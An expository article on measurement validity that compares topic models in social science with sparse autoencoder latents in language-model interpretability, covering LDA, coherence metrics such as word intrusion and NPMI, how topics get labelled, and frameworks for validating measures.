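# Interpretability and measurement validity: topic models in social science and sparse autoencoder latents

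## Topic models, sparse autoencoders and the step from reading to measuring

A topic model is a statistical method for finding sets of words that tend to appear in the same documents and estimating how much of each document draws on each set. Computer scientists built topic models to help people search and browse archives too large to read. Social scientists then began to treat the estimates as measurements, for example of how much attention a senator gives to immigration.

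A sparse autoencoder is a more recent tool for studying how language models work internally. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses each list using a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these units seem to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Arabic text or the Golden Gate Bridge.

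Someone has to name each topic in a topic model and each latent in a sparse autoencoder. They look at a sample of its words or passages, recognise a subject and write down a name, which is all that most people see afterwards. The name may fit everything in the sample and still be wrong for the other words or passages. Political methodologists have worried about this since topic models entered their field around 2010, and researchers who study language models now have a similar worry.

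### Latent Dirichlet allocation

The simplest topic model, and the one that many others extend, is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, start from an invented account of how documents come about. A topic, in this account, is a probability distribution over words: it gives every word in the vocabulary a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. A topic about genetics gives a high probability to "gene" and "dna" and next to none to "opera". All the documents in a collection share the same topics, but each document mixes them in its own proportions. The model then supposes that each document arises like this:

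1. Draw the document's topic proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which yields sets of shares that add up to one.
2. For each word position, pick one topic at random, with the topic proportions as the odds.
3. Pick the word from that topic's distribution.

Nobody thinks writers work this way. Word order plays no part at all, for instance. But the account is precise enough to calculate with. The chance of meeting a given word at any position in a document is a weighted average over the topics:

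p(word) = Σₖ (proportion of topic k) × (probability of the word in topic k)

Take a document with two topics, in proportions 0.7 and 0.3. The first topic gives "health" a probability of 0.30 and the second gives it 0.05. Then

p("health") = 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.21 + 0.015 = 0.225

so "health" should make up 22.5% of the document, or about 45 words in a text of 200. (In a real topic even the most probable words usually have probabilities of a few per cent, so the real figure would be much smaller.) The same numbers also work in the other direction. When "health" does occur in this document, the odds that it came from the first topic are 0.21 to 0.015, or about 93%.

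To fit the model, the analyst works backward from the words to the topics and proportions, which are hidden, hence "latent" in the method's name. An exact answer would require summing over exponentially many possible assignments of words to topics, so programs approximate it. The algorithm of Blei and colleagues starts with provisional topics and splits each word occurrence among them, much as the example split "health" 93 to 7. It adds up the splits within each document to estimate that document's topic proportions, then uses the proportions to revise the splits. Once both settle, it pools the splits from all the documents to re-estimate each topic's word probabilities. It repeats these steps until another round no longer improves the fit.

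Fitting a topic model produces essentially two tables. One has a row for each topic and a column for each word in the vocabulary. The other has a row for each document and a column for each topic, and its entries are the topic proportions that social scientists later used as measures. The analyst has to choose the number of topics beforehand, and the topics in both tables are identified only by number.

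The algorithm looks for distributions that make the observed words probable, without any reference to meaning. These distributions often look like subjects because of a rather lucky fact about language. Blei (2012), in *Probabilistic topic models*, remarks that researchers adopted the name "topic model" retrospectively, because the results turned out to be interpretable for almost any collection. In a footnote, the 2003 paper explains that it uses the word "topic" to exploit intuitions about text, and makes "no epistemological claims" for topics beyond their use in representing probability distributions over words.

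### Sparse autoencoders

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called the activation vector, for every token. Earlier research established that these vectors carry a good deal of information about grammar and meaning. This information is hard to extract by studying the vector's positions (the model's neurons) one at a time, because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things.

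Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find better units. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input by way of an intermediate code. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the formulation now in common use, which in its basic form has an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild it. The code z has one entry for each latent, the name for a unit of the autoencoder, and there can be more latents than there are numbers in x. ReLU sets negative values to zero. The matrices W and the offsets b are what training adjusts. Each latent has its own column in W_dec, which is a direction in the model's activation space, and the decoder rebuilds x by adding up these directions, each multiplied by the activation value of its latent, plus the offset. Training minimises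 a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the activation values times a constant λ that the researcher picks. A larger λ pushes more latents to exactly zero. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest values in the code. Both approaches are motivated by the assumption that a whole corpus may touch on a vast number of concepts while any single passage involves only a few.

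As a toy example of this trade-off, let the activation vector be x = (2.2, 1.6), and ignore the offsets. One latent has the direction (1, 0) and another has (0.6, 0.8), both of length one. With activation values 1 and 2 they rebuild x perfectly, since (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6). With λ = 0.1 the loss is 0 + 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3. Now suppose a third latent points straight along x. It can rebuild x alone with an activation value of about 2.72, for a loss of about 0.27. So if this combination is common and there is a latent to spare, training can lower the loss by giving the combination its own latent. The loss doesn't depend on whether the language model treats the combination as one thing.

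Sparse autoencoders resemble topic models fairly closely. Both describe each item in a collection as a weighted sum of a few shared components, and Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, derive the sparse autoencoder's loss from a continuous relative of LDA. But the two methods differ in ways that matter for measurement. Topic proportions add up to one within a document, so more of one topic means less of the others, while activation values have no such constraint. Activation values also usually belong to a single token in its context, although researchers sometimes train sparse autoencoders on vectors for whole passages. Finally, a topic model works on the text itself, whereas a sparse autoencoder works on what a language model has computed from the text. A claim about a latent can therefore be about texts or about the language model, and people do not always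 say which they mean.

### How topics and latents get their labels

Researchers usually start interpreting a topic by reading its top words, the most probable words in the topic. Blei, Ng and Jordan fitted 100 topics to 16,000 Associated Press articles and labelled some of them this way. The topic they called "Education" has the top words "school", "students", "schools", "education" and "teachers", and the label seems obvious. But the same list of fifteen words also includes "Manigat", "Namphy" and "Haiti" further down. Leslie Manigat and Henri Namphy both ruled Haiti in 1988. A reader choosing a label will easily pass over these words, but they have a high probability in the topic, so the model could well assign a sizeable share of "Education" to an article about a Haitian coup.

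Reading documents gives the labeller more to go on. The political scientist Justin Grimmer applied a topic model to press releases from the United States Senate. He labelled each topic after reading ten releases drawn at random from those that very probably belonged to it, as he describes in *A Bayesian Hierarchical Topic Model for Political Texts* (Grimmer 2010). He also had the computer pick out ten distinctive word stems per topic using mutual information, which measures how much knowing that a stem occurs in a release reduces the uncertainty about whether the release belongs to the topic. This favours words that are common inside the topic and rare outside it. The stems for the topic he labelled "FEMA", after the federal disaster agency, include "disast", "storm" and "flood", and hardly anyone would need to read the releases to label it. The stems for another topic begin "000", "project",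 "500", "univers". Grimmer labelled that topic with an abbreviation for appropriations to the home state, which he can hardly have worked out from the stems alone.

A sparse autoencoder may have far too many latents for anyone to label by hand, so researchers mostly use language models to label them. In the basic procedure that Peng and colleagues describe, a language model receives texts on which a latent's activation is high and texts on which it is low, then generates a label for what the high-activation texts have in common. To check the label, a language model marks which texts in a set contain the concept, and the researcher compares these marks with the latent's actual activations. The degree of agreement is the automated interpretability score.

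Some of the resulting labels are very specific. One latent, from a sparse autoencoder trained on speeches in Congress, is labeled "Criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress". Most of the passages that activate it fit the label reasonably well. In them, speakers complain that a bill contains no action, or that doing nothing is the worst thing Congress can do. But one passage is the old saying that evil triumphs when good men do nothing, which is a complaint about inaction but not explicitly about Congress. Perhaps the latent activates on talk of inaction in general. The passages can hardly show whether it does, because they all come from Congressional speeches, where almost any criticism is likely to involve Congress in some way.

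### From browsing to measuring

This looseness did little harm in the uses LDA's inventors had in mind. Blei and colleagues wanted short descriptions of documents that would help with classification, summarisation and judgments of relevance. Blei later imagined a reader browsing the *New York Times* archive by theme, going from foreign policy to the conflict in the Middle East and then through fifty years of coverage, with pointers to the original articles throughout. Such a reader would notice if a theme's name was misleading when they opened the articles.

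Political scientists wanted to know what politicians talk about, but reading and coding every statement by hand cost too much to do for a whole legislature. In *How to Analyze Political Attention with Minimal Assumptions and Costs*, Quinn, Monroe and colleagues (2010) presented a topic model that estimates topics from legislative speeches, so researchers don't have to define the categories in advance. Quinn and colleagues applied it to more than 118,000 Senate speeches from 1997 to 2004 and used the results to study the political agenda.

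Grimmer's study, from the same year, shows what changes when a topic model's output is used as a measure. He began with a concept, meaning something the researcher wants to measure and can define without reference to the model. His concept was a senator's "expressed agenda", the attention the senator gives to different issues in public statements. He then fitted a model with 43 topics to 24,236 press releases from 2007. Unlike LDA, the model assigns each release to a single topic, so the measure is in effect the share of a senator's releases under each label. By this measure Daniel Akaka, who chaired the Veterans' Affairs committee, gave 36% of his releases to veterans' issues, 20 percentage points more than the next senator. This figure depends on choices that aren't visible in the result. Grimmer tried between 5 and 85 topics and found that too few combined separate issues and too many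 split single ones. He settled on 43 as a "decent middle ground", with some support from a second model that set the number of topics automatically.

More researchers began using topics as measurements. Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021), in *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, looked at the 20 articles that mentioned topic models in three leading political science journals between January 2018 and January 2021. Thirteen used topics as the outcome to be explained, and eight used them as a predictor. Blei had already warned in 2012 that using a topic model to measure some external variable is difficult and needs careful validation, meaning evidence that the number measures what the researcher says it does.

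Exploring a collection and measuring a concept in it can look alike because both involve a list of labeled topics, but mistakes have different consequences. If researchers only use topics to decide what to read, a bad topic wastes some of their time. When they use a topic's numbers in place of reading, a wrong label becomes part of the finding. Ying and colleagues give the example of a topic whose ten top words are "health", "care", "access", "affordable", "services", "coverage", "healthcare", "medicaid", "mental" and "medicare". They found it hard to tell from this kind of output whether a topic concerns healthcare or reproductive rights. If women in a legislature score higher on the topic than men, a researcher can't tell from the top words whether women talk more about healthcare or more about reproductive rights.

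Peng and colleagues make a similar distinction for sparse autoencoders. They think the tool is good at discovering concepts that the researcher could not have specified beforehand, but often worse than simple alternatives at acting on a concept the researcher already has in mind, such as detecting it in a text. This distinction is useful, but it differs from the one between exploring and measuring. For example, they count finding out which concepts a language model represents when it does addition as discovery. The result may well be a discovery in the sense that it is surprising, but it is also a claim about the inside of the model, and that claim is false if the labels are wrong.

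A person may recognise a single clear subject in a topic's top words or in the passages that activate a latent. In both fields, it is an open question how much this shows about whether the topic's or latent's numerical value tracks that subject in the texts nobody read. Latents require a further inference, from the texts that activate them to what the language model represents and to what it uses when it produces its output.

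## What it means for a topic to be coherent, and how coherence is tested

Most people who see "school", "students" and "teachers" in a list of top words will think of education. Researchers call this recognition coherence. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) describe it as an intangible sense that a set of words, seen together, brings an identifiable category to mind, and they don't try to define it more exactly. By this description, coherence depends on the reader as well as the words. "Spore", "basidia" and "hyphae" form an obvious group for someone who studies fungi, but many other people would not know the words "basidia" and "hyphae".

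Researchers often use "coherent" and "interpretable" as if they meant the same thing, although a person might want several different things from an interpretable topic. Doogan and Buntine (2021), in *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?*, draw four understandings of interpretability from the literature:

- People find it easy to label the topic's top words.
- Different people agree on the label.
- People find it easy to label the documents that belong to the topic.
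- The top words describe those documents.

Coherence mostly concerns how easily people can label a topic's top words. But topic proportions describe documents, so anyone using them to measure something should also care whether the top words match the documents, and sometimes they don't. Doogan and Buntine fitted topic models to tweets about Australian politics, and one topic had the top words "law", "bill", "power", "gun", "democracy", "control", "freedom", "rule", "protect" and "legislation". Experts who saw only these words labelled the topic "Gun control", while experts who read its most representative tweets chose "Foreign Interference Act". A researcher who used this topic's proportions to measure attention to gun control would have measured attention to the Foreign Interference Act instead.

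### Word intrusion and topic intrusion

Early researchers mostly compared topic models by held-out likelihood. They fitted a model to part of a collection and calculated the probability it assigned to the words in the remaining documents. A model might do well on this test of prediction with topics that make no sense to a person. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested the topics themselves by giving human readers two tasks.

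Word intrusion works like this:

1. The researcher takes the five most probable words in a topic.
2. The researcher adds an intruder, a word with a low probability in this topic and a high probability in some other topic. The low probability makes it unlikely that the intruder fits the topic's subject. The high probability elsewhere means that readers can't spot it just because it is rare.
3. A reader sees the six words in random order and picks the one that doesn't belong.
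4. The topic's score, which Chang and colleagues call model precision, is the share of readers who pick the intruder.

Most people quickly pick "apple" as the intruder in "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig", "cow". They can only guess with "car", "teacher", "platypus", "agile", "blue", "Zaire", and a random guess is right one time in six. Eight people judged each topic in the original study. If all eight guessed at random, five or more would find the intruder in only about one topic in 200, so a score that high is unlikely to be luck.

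A score can also fall below chance, because readers who can't find the intruder may all choose the same wrong word. One topic from *New York Times* articles had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight readers chose "taxis" as the intruder, so at most one found the real one. The low score is appropriate, since the readers noticed a word that doesn't fit a topic about legislation.

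The topic intrusion test uses documents as well as topics. A reader sees the title and first few sentences of a document, along with four topics, each shown as its eight most probable words. Three of the topics have the highest proportions in the document, and the researcher picks the fourth at random from the topics with low proportions. The reader has to say which topic doesn't belong, and would be right one time in four by guessing at random.

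To score this task, Chang and colleagues take into account how bad each mistake is according to the model:

topic log odds = average over readers of log(proportion of the intruder ÷ proportion of the topic the reader chose)

Suppose the intruder topic has a proportion of 0.01 in the document, and half the readers choose it while the other half choose a topic with a proportion of 0.20. Each correct choice contributes log 1 = 0 and each wrong one contributes log(0.01 ÷ 0.20), about −3.0, so the average score is about −1.5. The best possible score is 0. The Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored well. The article "Book" scored badly, perhaps because it touches on history, science and commerce, and the readers and the model divided it among topics differently.

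Topic intrusion comes closer than word intrusion to testing measurement, but only coarsely. Readers only have to tell a document's most prominent topics from one that is nearly absent. They could do this perfectly even if the model had estimated a topic's proportion at 0.3 when 0.1 would have been more accurate.

Chang and colleagues used both tasks to compare LDA with two related models on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 and 150 topics. One of the related models, the correlated topic model, allows for some topics tending to appear together. It usually had the best held-out likelihood. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, its average log likelihood per word was −7.39, against −7.43 for LDA. Yet its topics did worst with human readers on both tasks. Across the models, word intrusion scores tended to fall as held-out likelihood rose.

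Part of this result may come from the way the task works. When topics are correlated, the intruder can come from a topic closely related to the one under test, which makes it harder to spot. Chang and colleagues raise this possibility, and also suggest that topics become more fine-grained and less useful to people as their number grows. The result therefore doesn't establish that better fit makes topics less coherent, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model chosen for its fit will have topics that make sense.

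### Normalised pointwise mutual information

It takes time and money to have people judge every topic in every version of a model, so researchers looked for an automatic substitute. The most common one is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which rests on the idea that words from the same category tend to occur near each other. For two words a and b,

NPMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) ÷ (p(a) × p(b))] ÷ (−log p(a, b))

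Here p(a) is the probability that a short window of text, often ten words long, contains the word a, and p(a, b) is the probability that it contains both a and b. Researchers estimate these probabilities by counting the windows that contain these words in a large reference corpus such as Wikipedia.

Take two words with probabilities 0.01 and 0.02. If they occurred independently, a window would contain both with probability 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. Suppose the actual figure is 0.002, ten times as high. Then

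NPMI = log 10 ÷ (−log 0.002) ≈ 2.30 ÷ 6.21 ≈ 0.37

NPMI is 1 for words that only ever occur together, 0 for words that occur independently, and approaches −1 for words that almost never occur together. The division makes common and rare words comparable. Two words that always occur together would otherwise score about 4.6 if each had a probability of 0.01 and about 9.2 if each had a probability of 0.0001, but after the division both pairs score 1. To score a whole topic, researchers add up or average the values for all pairs of its top words (45 pairs for ten words).

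The NPMI calculation doesn't use topic proportions, so two topics with the same top words get the same score even if the model assigns them to completely different documents.

The main evidence that NPMI agrees with human judgment comes from Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*. They had people rate, on a three-point scale, how well the words went together in each topic from the study by Chang and colleagues, then averaged the scores over all the topics in each model. When the reference corpus came from the same source as the topics, the correlation between NPMI and the human ratings was 0.90 for Wikipedia and 0.98 for news. Without NPMI's normalizing division, the Wikipedia correlation was only 0.49.

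These correlations are very high, but each is based on only nine models. Lau and colleagues also built a program that does the word intrusion task automatically, and for single topics its scores correlated with those of human readers at only about 0.6. The readers didn't agree perfectly with each other either. When Lau and colleagues split them into two groups, the groups' scores correlated at about 0.75. Social scientists often use one or two topics from a model as measures, so they need to know how good those particular topics are, not just the average over 50 or 100 topics.

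### Comparing NPMI with human judgment again

By 2021, computer scientists were developing neural topic models, which they fit with neural networks, often using word vectors learned from large amounts of text. Hoyle and colleagues reviewed forty papers that introduced such models. All forty claimed better coherence than earlier models, and none included a systematic human evaluation. Most used NPMI, which depends on the reference corpus, but only about a quarter explicitly identified the corpus they had used.

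The evidence that NPMI matched human judgment came from older kinds of topic model, and there was reason to doubt that it applied to newer ones that use word vectors. Word vectors capture much the same co-occurrence statistics as NPMI, so these models could produce topics that have high NPMI but don't help anyone understand the collection.

To find out, Hoyle and colleagues compared LDA with two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, on about 28,500 Wikipedia articles and about 273,000 *New York Times* articles. For each model and collection, they used the 50 topics from the version with the highest NPMI. At least fifteen people judged each topic in each of two tasks. They calculated that the eight used in earlier work were too few to detect realistic differences between models. In one task, people rated the top ten words as not very, somewhat or very related, on a scale from 1 to 3. The other was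 word intrusion with five of the top ten words and one intruder, so guessing again succeeds one time in six.

D-VAE clearly scored highest on NPMI, with LDA clearly second, but the differences in human judgments were much smaller. D-VAE did better on word intrusion and LDA did better on the ratings, with averages close throughout, at 2.5 to 2.8 for the ratings and 70% to 80% for intrusion. For single topics, automated scores correlated with human judgments at 0.27 to 0.48 with most reference corpora, and as low as 0.17 when the reference corpus was a small set of documents held out from the training collection. These correlations cover both NPMI and C_v, another popular score that builds on NPMI.

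Hoyle and colleagues then estimated how often the automated scores would mislead a researcher about which of two models is better. They pooled the 150 topics from a collection, drew two random sets of 50 and treated these as the output of two competing models. For each pair, they tested whether the automated scores differed significantly and whether the human scores did. The false discovery rate is the share of significant differences in the automated score for which people saw no meaningful difference. Over 1,000 repetitions, it was between 31% and 48% for NPMI and between 19% and 45% for C_v, depending on the task and the corpora.

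Some of the topics on which NPMI and people disagreed most help to explain these numbers. These five come from the *New York Times*:

| Some of the topic's words | NPMI | Average rating (1 to 3) | Readers who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, nyse | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| condolences, mourns, board_of_directors, esteemed | 0.38 | 2.60 | 23% |
| bedroom, bath, taxes, listed, broker | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
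| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, uninsured | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| city, mayor, new_york, officials, governor | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

Every reader found the intruder in the topic about city and state government, although that topic has the lowest NPMI of the five. Hoyle and colleagues suggest that NPMI can be low for related words like these because they don't often occur within ten words of each other.

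Only 23% of readers found the intruder in either the topic with "bedroom" or the topic with "condolences", barely better than guessing. But the words are typical of real estate listings and obituaries, both common kinds of text in the *New York Times*. The topics matched real categories in the collection, but people who saw only a few words failed to recognise them. A researcher who discarded every topic with a low intrusion score would have lost two topics that might have been good measures.

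The obituary topic also shows that the two human tasks can give different results. People rated its words as fairly closely related but still couldn't find the intruder. Perhaps "board_of_directors" seemed out of place to people who didn't know that organisations publish notices when a board member dies. Conversely, people rated the abbreviations from company earnings reports as barely related, even though 77% of them found the intruder.

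Part of the problem is that people can't judge words they don't know. Readers said they were familiar with the words in topics from LDA and ETM more than 90% of the time, but only 70% of the time for D-VAE. People who knew the words in the fungus topic rated it 2.6 on average, while those who didn't rated it 2.1. When Hoyle and colleagues left out the answers of people unfamiliar with a topic's words, the correlations between human judgments and automated scores mostly rose, to 0.59 at best. Even then, the best automated score showed differences that people didn't see about one time in six.

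### Specialised collections

Social scientists usually study specialized collections, such as parliamentary debates or the tweets of one political community, rather than general ones like Wikipedia, and they usually know the material well. Doogan and Buntine tried to reproduce this situation with Australian tweets. They asked four people with relevant expertise to write a label for each topic, or say that they couldn't, instead of rating the words on a scale. They compared the results with several coherence scores, including NPMI. None of the scores correlated significantly with the number of experts who could label a topic, or with how far the experts agreed on the label.

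One of the topics that the experts couldn't label had the top words "red", "wear", "flag", "blue", "gold", "black", "tape", "tie", "green" and "iron". The words are related, but they don't amount to a subject in Australian politics. The topic still ranked ninth out of 60 by NPMI. This is not so surprising, because Doogan and Buntine's standard version of NPMI used Wikipedia as the reference corpus, where names of colours often occur together.

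When Doogan and Buntine computed the NPMI coherence score from Australian news articles, it correlated strongly (0.83) with how well the topic words matched the tweets, but only for the top quarter of the LDA topics. They found no similar correlation for MetaLDA, the other model they tested. A reference corpus close to the subject may help, but the evidence is limited to one result for some of one model's topics.

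In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) tested six topic models on 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals. The six include BERTopic and Top2Vec, newer methods that group documents by their vectors. Five philosophy students trained in the field did the word intrusion task. Each question mixed four of a topic's top words with one intruder, so a random guess would be right one time in five. The automated coherence score was C_v.

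Top2Vec had the highest C_v of the six models, between 0.72 and 0.80 depending on the number of topics, but the lowest intrusion score, at 69%. BERTopic had the second-lowest C_v, between 0.52 and 0.62, and the highest intrusion score, at 90%. A researcher choosing by C_v would have picked the model whose topics made the least sense to readers who knew the field. The margins of error are wide, and the study isn't a direct repeat of the 2021 experiment because Prouteau and colleagues didn't test NPMI. But since the readers knew the subject, unfamiliar words alone can't explain why C_v and the intrusion scores disagreed.

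Prouteau and colleagues also noticed that readers did somewhat worse when the intruder was closer in meaning to the topic's top words. In a topic about planets, for example, "comet" would be harder to spot than "sonata". Some models had drawn easier intruders than others, though correcting for this didn't change the models' ranking. The effect still complicates any comparison, because the intruder comes from another topic in the same model, so a topic's score depends partly on the model's other topics.

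Another weakness of word intrusion is that it tests topics one at a time, so a model could score well even if several of its topics were about nearly the same thing. Prouteau and colleagues therefore added a task called topic word mixing, in which readers see eight words and decide whether they come from one topic or two. Top2Vec did worst on word intrusion but best on this task, so its topics seem easy to tell apart even though many are hard to understand individually. This result is less secure, however, because readers agreed with each other much less than on word intrusion.

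The automated scores remain in wide use. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) still reports NPMI and C_v, while acknowledging that they don't match human judgment very well. It also uses a language model in place of people for both the rating task and word intrusion, which is becoming common. Earlier work found that a language model's ratings agree with people's ratings better than the older scores do. If so, they are a better automatic test of coherence, though they may not show whether a topic's label is correct.

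### How readers arrive at a label

A topic's label is a reader's interpretation of its words, and readers may interpret the same words differently. Hingmire, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Objectifying the Subjective*, asked 36 people to label topics and explain their reasoning. The topics came from research papers on language processing, speeches in the United States Senate and questions about software design. Each person saw the 25 most probable words for each of five topics, which produced 180 labels with explanations.

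Hingmire and colleagues conclude from these explanations that people interpret topics by anchoring and adjustment, which psychologists have also described in other judgments made under uncertainty. Readers form a first idea of the subject from a few words that stand out to them, then adjust it to fit the other words, often only slightly. A word can stand out because it is near the top of the list, familiar to the reader or recently in the news.

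One topic from the Senate speeches included the words "freedom", "religious", "american", "government", "cuba", "liberty", "war" and "cuban". One reader started from the top two words, "freedom" and "religious", labelled the topic "Religious Freedom in American Government", and wasn't sure the words about Cuba belonged. Another started from Cuba, war and freedom, chose "Spanish-American War", and thought the religious words didn't fit. A war fought in 1898 is an unlikely main subject for speeches from 2015 to 2017, when the United States was restoring diplomatic relations with Cuba, but the word list alone doesn't rule it out.

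Readers also drew on events that happened after the speeches, even though they knew when the speeches were given. In 2024, one reader labelled a topic about Russia, China, Ukraine and foreign policy "Ukraine and Russian Conflict", and cited the current war as the reason. A historian who used this label could easily conclude that senators were already talking a lot about a war that began on its present scale in 2022.

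Hingmire and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, rate how related each topic's words were. It gave the topic with religion and Cuba the highest possible score, 3 out of 3, every time. Yet people's assessments agreed less on this topic than on any of the other fourteen. GPT-3.5-Turbo is now very old, and a newer model might make finer distinctions. But even a perfect rating of how related the words are would not show which label is right.

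The study is small, and many participants were people the researchers could easily reach. A single researcher analysed the explanations, so anchoring and adjustment is a plausible but not established account of what readers do. The disagreements over labels don't depend on that account, though.

### What a high intrusion score shows

When most readers find the intruder, the topic's top words share something that people can recognize and that the intruder lacks. This result is unlikely to occur by chance. But readers can find the intruder without knowing what the words share, or agreeing on it. Everyone would find an intruder like "touchdown" in the topic from Ying and colleagues that could be about healthcare or reproductive rights, whichever of the two subjects they had in mind.

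Hingmire and colleagues make this point with two topics that Egami and colleagues found in survey answers about immigration. The topics share five of their ten top words, including the stems of "deport" and "illegal". After careful checking, Egami and colleagues labelled one "Crime, small amount of jail time, then deportation" and the other "No prison, deportation". The second most probable word in the "No prison" topic is "prison". Finding an intruder in either list would not help a reader work out that respondents in the "No prison" topic were against prison, which someone measuring opinion would most need to know.

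Word intrusion also tests only a small part of a topic. If each of the five top words has a probability of 3%, they account for 15% of the topic, and the other 85% belongs to words that readers never see. Ying and colleagues later revised the intrusion tasks to draw on more of a topic's words and to test labels directly. Other researchers have adapted the idea of an intruder to sparse autoencoder latents.

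The "Education" topic from the Associated Press articles would probably get a perfect score on the original task, because almost any intruder would stand out among its five most probable words. The words about Haiti rank too low to appear. In the original study they couldn't have appeared at any rank, because Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns before fitting their models. They had found in early trials that readers needed too much general knowledge to judge names. Removing names was sensible for a test of coherence, but it took out the words a reader would have needed to notice the articles on Haiti.

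## What it means for a number to measure a concept

In a coherence test, people judge the words in a topic, but not whether a senator who scores 0.20 on a "health care" topic gives health care twice as much attention as one who scores 0.10. That second judgement is about validity, the degree to which a number measures the concept a researcher says it measures. Psychologists developed most of the theory of validity for tests of intelligence and personality, and political scientists later adapted it to concepts like democracy.

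### From a concept to a score

*Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) distinguishes four levels, from a general idea to a number. Suppose a researcher wants to compare how much attention US senators give to health care in their social media posts.

1. The background concept is everything people might mean by the term. Attention to health care could mean how often a senator mentions it, or how hard the senator works on it out of public view. Health care itself may or may not include abortion.
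2. The systematised concept is the particular meaning that the researcher chooses and spells out. Here it might be the share of a senator's posts in a year that are mainly about how people get or pay for medical care, including veterans' hospitals but not abortion law.
3. The indicator is the procedure that produces the scores. The researcher fits a topic model to all the posts, picks the topic with top words like "health", "care" and "medicare", and averages its proportion over each senator's posts.
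4. The scores are the results for individual cases, such as 0.20 for one senator and 0.10 for another.

On Adcock and Collier's definition, measurement is valid when a researcher can meaningfully interpret the scores in terms of the systematised concept.

The second and third levels already differ in this example, because the concept is a share of posts while the indicator is an average share of words. Suppose one senator writes ten posts, two of them about health care. Those two have a topic proportion of 0.8 each, and the other eight have a proportion of 0.05. The score is (2 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.05) ÷ 10 = 0.20, which happens to match the true share of two posts in ten. Another senator mentions health care in passing in every post, with a proportion of 0.20 each time, and also scores 0.20, even though none of the posts are mainly about health care.

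The researcher could fix this by changing the indicator, for example by counting only posts in which the topic's proportion is above one half. Or the researcher could decide that passing mentions are also a kind of attention, and change the systematised concept. Adcock and Collier allow for both, and call the second a "friendly amendment" if it captures the original idea better. For instance, scholars who defined democracy by its electoral procedures noticed that some elected governments in Central and South America had little authority over the military, so they added a requirement that the elected government have real power to rule.

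Researchers can also amend a concept too much. Those who use topic models often see the topics before they have settled on a concept. If they keep adjusting the concept to fit a topic, the topic will measure it by definition, but the concept may not interest anyone else.

People who think abortion is health care will object to the senators' scores because they disagree with the definition of health care. Adcock and Collier treat such disputes as separate from measurement validity. In their example, someone who doubts that Mexico before 2000 deserved a 5 out of 10 for democracy may doubt that the indicator captures a particular definition of democracy, or may doubt the definition itself. These doubts need different evidence to settle them. The distinction is sensible, but it only works if the researcher publishes the definition, because readers who see only the label "health care" will supply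 their own.

A measure can also be valid for some cases and not for others. Adcock and Collier describe a five-country study of political participation that used party membership as one of its indicators. Party membership meant roughly the same thing in four countries but something different in the United States, so the researchers used involvement in election campaigns there instead. A measure's validity can also change over time. A senator's posts about "health" might have been mostly about insurance in 2019, while many would have been about a pandemic in 2020. Birkenmaier, Lechner and Wagner (2023) argue in *ValiTex* that researchers need to validate a text-based measure every time they apply it in a new context. They point out that no theory of language justifies these methods in general. Researchers rely on them because the methods have worked on similar problems, or because nothing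 else can handle so much text.

### Kinds of evidence

Adcock and Collier found 37 adjectives that scholars had attached to the word "validity". Psychologists once treated the main types of validity as separate properties, and too often took any one of them as enough to establish that a test was valid. Most now regard them as kinds of evidence about a single property. Adcock and Collier therefore use "validity" only for that property and call the search for evidence "validation".

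Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied these ideas to computational systems. They focused on fairness, which, like attention, nobody can observe directly. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, summarises their framework: validity comes in degrees, depends on context and has seven components. The first five rows below broadly follow their definitions, and the last is the overall property.

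| Kind of validity | Question | What would count against the health care measure |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | Senators famous for their work on health policy score near zero |
| Content | Does the indicator cover the whole systematised concept and nothing else? | The topic misses posts about veterans' hospitals, or picks up posts about abortion law |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with other measures of the same concept? | The scores correlate weakly with the results of people reading and coding the posts |
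| Discriminant | Do the scores differ from measures of other concepts? | The scores correlate as strongly with attention to abortion as with hand-coded attention to health care |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict what the concept ought to predict? | Senators with high scores are no more likely to sponsor health bills the next year |
| Construct | Does the evidence as a whole support reading the scores as the concept? | Several well-founded expectations about the scores fail |

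Face validity is weak evidence because it depends on what people already believe. A column of mercury is a better measure of how hot something feels than a hand is, even though it doesn't look like one. Adcock and Collier avoid the term "face validity" because they found so many definitions of it.

To assess content validity, a researcher compares the indicator with the definition of the concept, which takes careful reading more than statistics. Adcock and Collier describe how Paxton checked several well-known measures of democracy this way. The measures' creators had included universal suffrage in their definitions of democracy, but their indicators only considered whether men could vote. When Paxton built an indicator that took women into account, the findings changed substantially. An indicator can also capture things outside the definition. Another measure of democracy used the share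 of votes won by all parties except the largest as a sign of political competition, and critics objected that this partly measured how many parties a country had.

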